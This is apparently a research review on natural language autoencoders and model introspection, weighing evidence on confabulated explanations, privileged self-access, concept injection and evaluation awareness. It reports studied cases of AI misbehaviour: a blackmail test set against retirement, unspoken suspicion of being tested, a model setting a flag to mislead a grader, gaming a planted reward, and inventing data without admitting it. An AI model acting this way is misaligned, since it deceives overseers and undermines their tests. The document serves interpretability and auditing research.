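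Denamganaï's results support the same conclusion. A paraphrase by an outside model typically moved the rebuilt vector by 2.1 percent of the distance to another activation's explanation, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2 percent. He interprets this to mean that any private convention concerns word order. But shuffling a sentence also destroys its ordinary meaning, which could explain the larger figure without a private convention. About 5 percent of the paraphrases seriously damaged the reconstruction, for no reason apparent in their wording.

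These tests would miss a code carried by the claims themselves. Suppose that whenever a price is high, a verbalizer writes that the seller wore a green hat. A careful paraphrase or a French translation would keep the green hat, so the reconstructor could still recover the price. The tests would find no hidden code, even though the text makes a false claim about the hat and never mentions the price.

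Dingeto found similar codes in small models trained on his template-based stories and marketplace scenes. They appeared in all five runs of standard training. One code used a detail that the target model had not yet processed when it produced the activation, so the verbalizer's text could not have been reporting that detail.

To detect the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. With the original reconstructor, the reconstruction depended on 53 to 89 percent of the claims in the places where a code had formed. With the independent one, the share fell to 8 to 23 percent, while true claims kept their effect. The same drop occurred when the independent reconstructor had trained on differently worded sentences, so unfamiliar phrasing didn't cause it.

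It isn't known whether large NLAs develop such codes. The toy models had only a handful of details to describe, and a code may form more easily there than in open-ended text. Denamganaï discusses work by Anurin that comes closer to testing this on real NLAs. In that work, reconstructors for one open model could use explanations written for another, but they lost roughly 20 to 60 percent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Most of the information must therefore be in a form that other models can use. The loss might come from a private code or from ordinary differences between the models.

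### Does training make the explanations worse?

Anthropic reported that the rate of false claims stayed flat, while the MATS researchers saw accuracy fall by almost two thirds. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and measured accuracy and usefulness separately. One judge saw only the explanation and answered questions about the text. A second compared each claim with the text, and a third counted defects in the writing.

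As FVE rose, the explanations became more useful but less reliable. An index of unsupported claims and writing defects correlated with FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate, even if neither affects the other, so these figures don't prove that better reconstruction requires more false claims.

To measure usefulness, the researchers paired closely related texts that called for different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and compared their explanations. After the warm start, the judge typically gave the correct answer two to three times as much probability with the right text's explanation as with the other text's. After a few hundred training steps, the ratio rose to between three and eleven.

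An explanation can gain information and lose accuracy at once because a wrong detail can still be a clue. One text gave Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they show that the text gives someone's real name, and two of them resemble the right surname. They would mislead a reader who needed the name, but they would help the reconstructor more than no name at all.

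Lek and colleagues applied the same judges to the NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Correct continuation chosen from ten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

For Qwen, 7.4 percent of claims were supported, close to the 7.6 percent that were true in the MATS result. The two teams used different texts, judges and scoring rules, so the match may be partly luck, but it makes a faulty judge a less likely explanation for the low rates. Some unsupported claims may be true of the activation even though the text doesn't state them, but that doesn't explain the invented names and quotations.

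The NLAs for the two larger models made fewer unsupported claims, and the one for Opus 4.6 did better on themes than any of the open ones. It would be a mistake to apply Qwen's error rate to Claude. But model size is only one of several differences. The Claude NLAs could write longer explanations, and according to *Some observations about NLA explanations*, Anthropic trained them with an undisclosed algorithm that may work better. Haiku 4.5 also judged their claims in three groups by specificity, which the other studies did not do. Nobody has yet run the same judge on both sets of NLAs, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the target model's size.

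Even on the most favorable reading, the text did not support about a third of the Opus 4.6 NLA's thematic claims and three quarters of its detailed ones. The explanations can still give useful ideas to a reader who knows this. The released NLAs let a judge pick the right continuation almost every time, and NLAs have helped auditors look for hidden goals. But high prediction scores are no reason to believe any particular sentence in an explanation.

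### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to make a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and the explanation correctly describes it as "horizontal". This rules out up and down, but left and right cancel each other out, so the best single guess is no better than before. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for an explanation that is true and informative.

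In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the text and a noisy copy of the activation, and removes the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" now lets the reconstructor identify "right", and the verbalizer is rewarded for including it. The table shows the share of claims that the text did not support.

| Target model | Standard training, repeated by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
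|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations remained about as useful for most predictions and had fewer writing defects. This shows that useful explanations don't require a high rate of confabulation. But most claims were still unsupported, because the new reward, like the old one, depends only on the activation and not on whether the text supports the claims.

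Denamganaï proposes a more direct change, rewarding explanations for helping a reader reject false alternatives. The reconstructor's output may already contain the information needed for this. A small probe trained on that output told original explanations from reworded ones 90 percent of the time, while the usual comparison of angles did so 53 percent of the time. But he had not yet tried the probe on explanations with false claims, which are harder to detect than changes in wording.

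Dingeto changed the target model instead. His method, RECAP, adds simple predictors while the target is training, so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. In the toy models, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On the pretrained model Pythia-160M, the verbalizer stated the chosen facts correctly only 44 to 46 percent of the time, though the control almost never did.

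RECAP's greater benefit is allowing a check that doesn't depend on the reconstruction. Dingeto had an adversary edit explanations to include lies while keeping a high reconstruction score, and the edits removed about 87 percent of the penalty the lies would otherwise have caused. A separate probe that read the activation directly still ranked true claims above lies 95 percent of the time, while the same kind of probe on an ordinary model did no better than chance. However, the developer has to choose the facts before training the target, so the check can't help with a plan or motive that nobody thought to include.

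## Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Most verbalizers start as copies of the target model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, this usually works better than starting from a different model, possibly because a model has privileged access to its own internals, meaning it can report on them more accurately than an equally capable outsider with the same evidence. If so, an auditor should train the model being audited to explain itself.

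Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A correct self-report is not enough, because a third party might have given the same answer.

*Looking Inward* (2024) introduced the usual test. Two models, A and B, train on the same data about A's behavior and then predict how A will respond to new prompts. If A does better, it may have privileged access to itself, or it may be the better learner, so the researchers repeat the test with B as the target. In their experiments, every model predicted its own behavior better than other models did. But a model can predict its own answer by computing it internally, without being able to describe how it did so.

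### Training models to explain their own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the same comparison to a model's internals. This is a different Li from the one whose team found that verbalizers may report their own knowledge instead of the target's.

The explainers were trained on three tasks. In the first, the explainer received the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature and described what activates the feature. In the second, activation patching (also called interchange intervention), the explainer predicted whether copying activations from the target's run on "Rome is the capital of" into its run on "Paris is the capital of" would change the target's answer, and if so, to what. In the third, input ablation, the target answered a multiple-choice question with a hint, and the explainer predicted the target's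 answer without the hint.

The table shows how often the explainers' predictions were completely right on the last two tasks.

| Task | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
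| Input ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Qwen and Llama each explained themselves better than the other model could explain them, so the result can't be due to one model being a better explainer in general. The untrained scores show that the models couldn't do the tasks until they were trained.

It is less clear that the explainers were reading activations. When Li and colleagues withheld the copied activation, Qwen's patching score on itself fell only from 64.0 to 59.9 percent, still above the 54.1 percent that Llama reached with the activation. The same was true with Llama as the target. More than half of each model's lead remained without the activation. In about half of the cases, the patch did not change the target's output, so the explainer only had to predict what the target would have said anyway, which a copy of the target can do by processing the prompt as usual.

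### Is it the same model or a similar one?

The feature descriptions allow a finer comparison because Li and colleagues also tried close relatives of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, as explainers. A judge model rated from 0 to 1 how well each description matched the feature's label on Neuronpedia. The last column gives simulation scores for descriptions of complete activation vectors, which the explainers had not been trained on.

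| Explainer | Similarity of its activations to the target's | Match with label | Simulation score, complete activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | identical | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.21 |

The target did no better than Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with nearly the same activations. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version scored higher for matching the labels, at 0.57 compared with 0.43 for Gemma-2-9B itself. On this task, the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

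Results from the 70B model support this reading. It needed an extra layer to translate the target's vectors into its own format. The model scored 0.13 on complete activations when that layer started from random values, and 0.34 when the researchers first trained the layer to match the two models' activations. Qwen did not get this initial training, so its low score may partly reflect a translation problem that more training could fix.

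Similarity still helps when training data is limited. With 0.8 percent of the training features, Llama reached 71 percent of its final score for matching the labels, while Qwen reached 35 percent of its own. The explainers' scores may also be too low. Li and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions that the judge had scored 0 and blamed poor Neuronpedia labels for about 43 of them. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". The explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts, but the label mentioned computational terms.

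*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) had already found a similar pattern in models' behavior. It compared models' answers to questions about language with the preferences implied by the probabilities they assign to text. One model's answers matched another's preferences better when the two models were more similar. After the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's answers matched its own preferences no better than they matched another model's.

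This confound also affects *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behavior more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The other models all came from different families, so the advantage could come from self-knowledge or from similarities within a model family.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

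*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) ran the comparison on a wider range of behavior. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It made the error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". A predictor has to forecast whether such an edit would change the behavior.

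They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 of these questions about themselves, and on the same number about each other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript and the proposed edit, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better.

Li and colleagues had found, with the same pair of models, that a model explains itself better than the other model can, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or both models may first have to learn the target model's general tendencies, which takes more data when the questions are varied than when they all concern a hint. Until someone tests this with more data, the advantage on hints is weak evidence that a model can explain its everyday behavior better than another model can.

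In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested instead whether a model's explanations follow its own behavior when that behavior changes. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of how its original version reacted to hints and similar cues. They used a penalty to keep its behavior close to the original, but it still drifted slightly. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behavior 79, 82 and 63 percent of the time on three tasks, although all of its training labels described the old behavior. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behavior better.

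Guo and colleagues also copied activations between prompts. Changes that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. The explanation seems to reuse the computation that produces the answer. This is good evidence that such explanations can depend on the model's own processing, but it doesn't show that another model would explain the answer less accurately.

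### Clues in the text

A model can also learn about itself by reading what it has written. Earlier work found that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, from a sentence it had just produced. Song and colleagues later found that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) summarizes evidence that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature, whatever the real setting is.

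A model can also infer the answer from the input alone. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reexamined a test in which models learn from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input's word vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

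### Decision weights with a known answer

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, removed both kinds of clue by planting random preferences. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 for each of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes. The character picked the option with the higher score:

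score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

Each *x* is the option's value on one attribute, and each *w* is a random weight between −100 and 100. If Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and −40 for size, and the condos are otherwise equal, a condo with 0.9 for light and 0.5 for size gets 72 − 20 = 52 points. One with 0.4 for light and 0.1 for size gets 32 − 4 = 28, so he chooses the first. The models were given the choices but never the weights.

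The researchers estimated the weights that each model had actually learned from its choices between new options. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute, so it had no choices of its own to read. These are the correlations between the reported weights and the learned ones:

| Who reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
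| Model with the planted preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after practice in reporting other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models scored low, so the answers did not come from common sense. Practice also raised the correlation for 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

These self-reports are accurate, but they don't establish privileged access. The original models were outsiders that had not seen the choices. An outsider that has seen them can estimate the weights with a standard regression, which is how the researchers got their answer key. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test for introspection, and that learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them. For the unplanted preferences, another model with similar ideas about what a character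 such as Jean Valjean would want in a cereal might have done just as well.

### Injected concepts

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested models on internal states that nobody could infer from the prompt. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes, he recorded a model's activation for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activation for other words. This left a vector *v* that stood roughly for bread. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In the injection trials, the software changed the residual stream at one layer:

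*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *α* is the strength of the injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The report had to come first because this kind of steering makes a model talk about the concept anyway, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best setting, a strength of 2 at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Injection at later layers sometimes made it mention the concept without reporting an injected thought, and very strong injections made it incoherent. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below 3 percent. Injection also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was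 no.

The result depended heavily on the prompt. When the question was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognized the concept internally. An auditor who doesn't know what to ask about would learn little from such an open-ended question.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered in the assistant role it learned in post-training, so they think post-training largely brings out the ability.

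In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 percent, again without false alarms. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". If the models could detect the content of the injected concept, even their wrong guesses should resemble it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

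Even the detection rates overstate how well Qwen detects injections. At many layers, it answered yes just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, it also claimed 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It still reported injections in itself more often than that, so some of the effect remains after these controls.

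Singh and colleagues tested whether the reports are about activations at all. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought here too. The models still failed to tell the two cases apart when they were also given the option of answering that someone had manipulated the prompt. A general sensitivity to anything odd would explain this.

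The criticism may not apply fully to Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test in this way. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could repeat a sentence and separately name a concept injected while they read it, so they did not simply confuse the injection with text. An alarm for unusual states could also be useful to an auditor, whatever triggered it. But the alarm alone would not explain the cause, and the models' accounts of the cause were mostly wrong.

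Training can improve the reports. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters correctly named "volcano" when that concept was briefly injected, though the fine-tuning had not included it. But a model can also learn to give the right report without using the state it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning had this effect, and that intervening on the internal signal during training corrected it. Accuracy on ordinary examples would not have revealed the problem, so a developer has to change the internal state and check that the report changes too.

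## How can claims about a model's beliefs be tested without an answer key?

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer named Kyle. In the simulated setting, Claude learns that Kyle plans to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the response, an explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If Opus 4.6 did suspect a test, its good behavior is weak evidence of what it would do in a real situation. The explanation can't be checked directly, because nobody can look up what Opus 4.6 believed.

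A model may also believe it is being evaluated without saying so. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to write type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a variable holds) more often in contexts that looked like evaluations. They then resampled the main model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being evaluated. A gap of 7.0 percent in type hints remained between contexts that looked like evaluations and those that didn't, and a smaller model kept a gap of 65.3 percent. The trained habit served as the answer key. Opus 4.6 had no such habit, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed an indirect test.

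### Changing the reasons to suspect a test

They changed conditions that should make Opus 4.6 more or less suspicious that it was being tested, and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, ran the NLA on each, and had a grader model read the explanations. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 explanations showed awareness of a test.

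The grader had to distinguish explanations that refer to a test from ones that describe test-like material. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counts as referring to a test, because GPQA is a benchmark of hard science questions, while "Indian chemistry exam format" only describes test-like material. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97 percent.

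The researchers first compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure exceeded 5 percent on 10 of the evaluations, and on seven of those Opus 4.6 never voiced suspicion. Among 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the measure flagged two (4 percent), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and under 1 percent for ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

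Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so a 5 percent cutoff doesn't reliably separate signal from noise. The difference between 26 percent and under 1 percent is much harder to attribute to noise.

Next, the researchers steered the model by recording its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested, subtracting its activations on a matched control prompt, and adding or subtracting the resulting vector at every layer. The vector was about a tenth as long as a typical activation. On all six evaluations, adding it raised the NLA measure and subtracting it lowered the measure. They also reanalyzed an earlier audit that had used subtraction on nine evaluations. Six of these had shown almost no awareness to begin with. On the other three, stronger subtraction steadily lowered both the NLA measure and the suspicion expressed in the model's output.

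The decrease is better evidence than the increase, because it suggests that the NLA's reports on unaltered transcripts depended on something Opus 4.6 had produced itself. The NLA reads the same activations that the researchers altered, so the increase may only reflect its ability to describe the vector they added. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses injected concept vectors to test that ability.

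Finally, Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like real requests. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which isomer it was. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within noise and some evaluations started too low to fall much.

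### Direction without calibration

These results support comparisons, such as "Opus 4.6 shows more signs of suspicion on this evaluation than on that one", but they don't measure how strong the suspicion is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a score of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is in an evaluation 20 percent of the time. They also say the rule of counting any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary.

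A simple calculation shows how much that rule matters. If each explanation has the same independent chance *p* of mentioning a test, and the researchers read *n* explanations per transcript, the share of transcripts they flag is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A score of 26 percent with 50 tokens corresponds to a *p* of about 0.6 percent. The same transcripts would have scored 6 percent with 10 tokens and 70 percent with 200 tokens, even though the model's beliefs were the same.

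The blackmail test showed a more serious problem, because the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion. This was the only evaluation on which the model voiced suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and so the only one where its own words provided much of an answer key. Sampling explains part of the gap. If a response of 3,000 tokens contains a 20-token remark about a test, 50 random tokens have only about a 28 percent chance of including any of it. But the researchers also ran the NLA on tokens right next to such remarks, and those explanations didn't express awareness either. An auditor therefore can't treat a low score as evidence that a model suspects nothing.

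Šekrst and Geld's objection about benchmark formatting applies to all three manipulations. One of the controls partly addresses it by using real conversations flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts. These resemble alignment evaluations in subject, and the measure was low on them too. A stricter test would also keep the format fixed, for example by comparing benchmark questions with identical ones that real students paste into a chat.

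Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to use the NLA rather than simply asking the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation. A model that rereads the whole transcript may notice clues it had not put together while responding, and a deceptive model might lie. They acknowledge that a linear probe might avoid both problems.

To test whether Opus 4.6 behaves differently when it suspects that it is being tested, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, this made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, with limited effects elsewhere. The result could mean that the model behaves worse in real use than in tests. It could also mean that asking whether a request is a test is part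 of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would ask this with real users too.

### Editing the explanation

An NLA allows a more direct experiment, because its reconstructor can turn any text into an activation. If an explanation describes a plan, researchers can edit the plan in the text and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the couplet about the man who grabbed a carrot, where the explanation suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme.

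1. They edited the explanation of the activation at the end of the first line, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited text into vectors.
3. They subtracted the original's vector from the edited one's to get a difference, Δ.
4. They added Δ to the model's real activation *h* at that one token and let the model write the second line:

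*h*′ = *h* + *α* × ‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here *α* sets the strength. At 0.5 or above, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. For example, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50 percent. Some other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

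They also tried replacing the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited text, but this had no effect on Opus 4.6's rhyme. The results may differ because replacement introduces all of the reconstructor's errors, while subtraction cancels the errors that the two texts share. The layer may matter too. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning, and replacement consistently produced "mouse".

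The experiment shows that a vector built from the edited text can change the rhyme when applied before the second line begins. This is consistent with a plan at that token but doesn't prove there is one. The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the vector might just make "mouse" more likely in general, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment also mostly tests the reconstructor, even though the verbalizer wrote the original text. A researcher who had guessed the plan could have written both texts by hand and perhaps got the same result.

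A second experiment avoids the problem of the repeated word. During an audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model had used a macro against instructions and then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader, though no grader had been mentioned. To study such cases, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a line of code that rewards even numbers, followed by a user's request for a random odd number. The model always gave an odd number without the code, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

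Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanations of a single token at the end of the code, and built a steering vector from the difference, averaged over five explanations. Adding it at that token made odd answers much more common than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit doesn't mention odd numbers, so the vector can't have worked just by making a word in the edit more likely. They take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief the model holds about the situation before it chooses a number.

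In Šekrst and Geld's weaker reading, the vector carries the content of the edit, and the model responds as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers lose points. The result would then show that something at that token influences the choice, but not whether it is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward some output. The share of even answers also depends on small details of the prompt and on the size of the reward, and the researchers found that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. When an answer changes this easily, a random vector is a weak control, and a vector from an equally large edit to an unrelated claim would be better.

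These experiments use activations rebuilt by the reconstructor, whereas the interchange interventions on neurons copy a value from a real second prompt. The reconstructor can produce activations that the model never would, so an experiment may fail only because the rebuilt vector was poor.

### Two diagnoses and how researchers checked them

Other case studies relied on evidence from outside the NLA. One concerned the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then took five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the explanations for the names of languages. The explanations mentioned the language of the reply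 well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from slight cues. The researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English for the training data but left the responses untranslated, and they later found training data that matched. This data strongly supports their account of the cause because the NLA had no part in producing it. It is weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 believed the user was Russian, since it could have taught the model to link certain cues directly to Russian replies.

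In the other case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's explanations, the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's.

To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. This confirms the main part of the explanation.

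The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That conclusion rests on when the NLA's explanations mentioned deception, and the graph doesn't test it. Šekrst and Geld see this as a general problem. Researchers can check explanations of ordinary behavior by other means, but they may have no other way to check explanations of hidden motives and suspicions, which are the ones an auditor most needs to check.

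It is also unclear how much the NLA contributed to these diagnoses. Karvonen and colleagues described each behavior, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. For the language switching, Opus 4.1 included the cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. For the calculator case, both models' first guess was correct every time. Neither model could have known the answers from the NLA paper, which appeared after their training. The people who wrote the descriptions did know the answers, which may have helped the models. Still, an auditor might have thought of searching the training data without an NLA.

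### Unspoken knowledge and unspoken steps

Bazzani and Mossing looked for unspoken content that does have an answer key. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog post's author, the historical period of an old book, or the native language of an English essay's writer. They worded each question 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA explanations of its own activations than when given the text. This suggests that the explanations can reveal something about a writer that the model doesn't report when asked, which is encouraging for cases like the Russian one. However, some of the extra accuracy might come from the verbalizer's own inferences.

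The experimenters also built 62 office tasks, such as looking up a citation, that Qwen couldn't complete because information was missing. They kept the cases in which it reliably invented the missing value and didn't admit it. Some explanations of activations from the invented passages used phrases such as "mock license records". On honest transcripts, about 1 percent of explanations falsely suggested an invention. The results varied too much between training runs to compare NLAs. The experimenters knew that the value was invented, but they couldn't tell from this test whether the model knew it was making something up or the verbalizer recognized placeholder text.

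A model may also not write down its intermediate reasoning. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests whether methods can identify this reasoning, using fill-in-the-blank sentences that require an unstated concept, such as "Texas" to link Dallas to Austin. It gives several methods the same activation and compares the concepts they name. The sentence determines the right answer, so no one has to judge what sounds plausible.

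Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen answer 4,913 competition math problems without writing any steps. They ran the NLA on the last token before each answer and took five explanations. Qwen passed a problem if Claude Opus 4.8 found a plausible description of the solution method, such as "using Vieta's formula", in any of the five.

This test is easy to pass. If each explanation had a 20 percent chance of naming a plausible method, about 67 percent of problems would pass. A plausible method also may not be the one Qwen used. A verbalizer that recovers the type of problem from the activation could name a textbook method from its own knowledge, just as an oracle can supply someone's country from a name. A stricter test would change one number in the problem and check whether the intermediate values in the explanation change accordingly.

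Even on this test, scores rose only during the first 100 training steps and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a solution method may help less than other details in rebuilding an activation, so training gradually replaces it.

### Did the influence change the answer?

An auditor often wants to know why a model did something. A model that agrees with a user's false claim may have been confused, or it may have known the claim was false and agreed anyway. Experimenters can test whether the user's opinion influenced the answer by removing that opinion from the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes, but they have no comparable test for what the model believed.

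Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read activations help predict the effects of their prompt edits. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted these effects no better with an NLA, an activation oracle or sparse autoencoder features than with the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the behavior and the part of the prompt that affected it, but they explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behavior.

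Explanations have uses other than predicting the effect of an edit, and the researchers did not let the predictor intervene on the model, because that would come close to running the experiment itself. But the test resembles what an auditor does when reading an explanation to find the cause of a behavior.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested whether explanations reveal the pressure on a model and, separately, whether they reveal its effect. He asked Qwen and Gemma models survey questions with and without pressure toward one option, and counted a model as swayed if its answer moved to that option. The NLAs explained the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A simple classifier using the words of the explanations predicted the model's answer with an AUC of 0.992 and the direction of the pressure with an AUC of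 0.814, but it did little better than chance at predicting whether the pressure had changed the answer.

| Kind of pressure | AUC from the explanation | AUC from the answer alone | AUC from a probe on the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person states a preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| "Most people chose" an option | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The explanations were no more useful than the answer itself. They did better on another dataset, at 0.829 to 0.920, but that dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, so similar wording may have helped the classifier.

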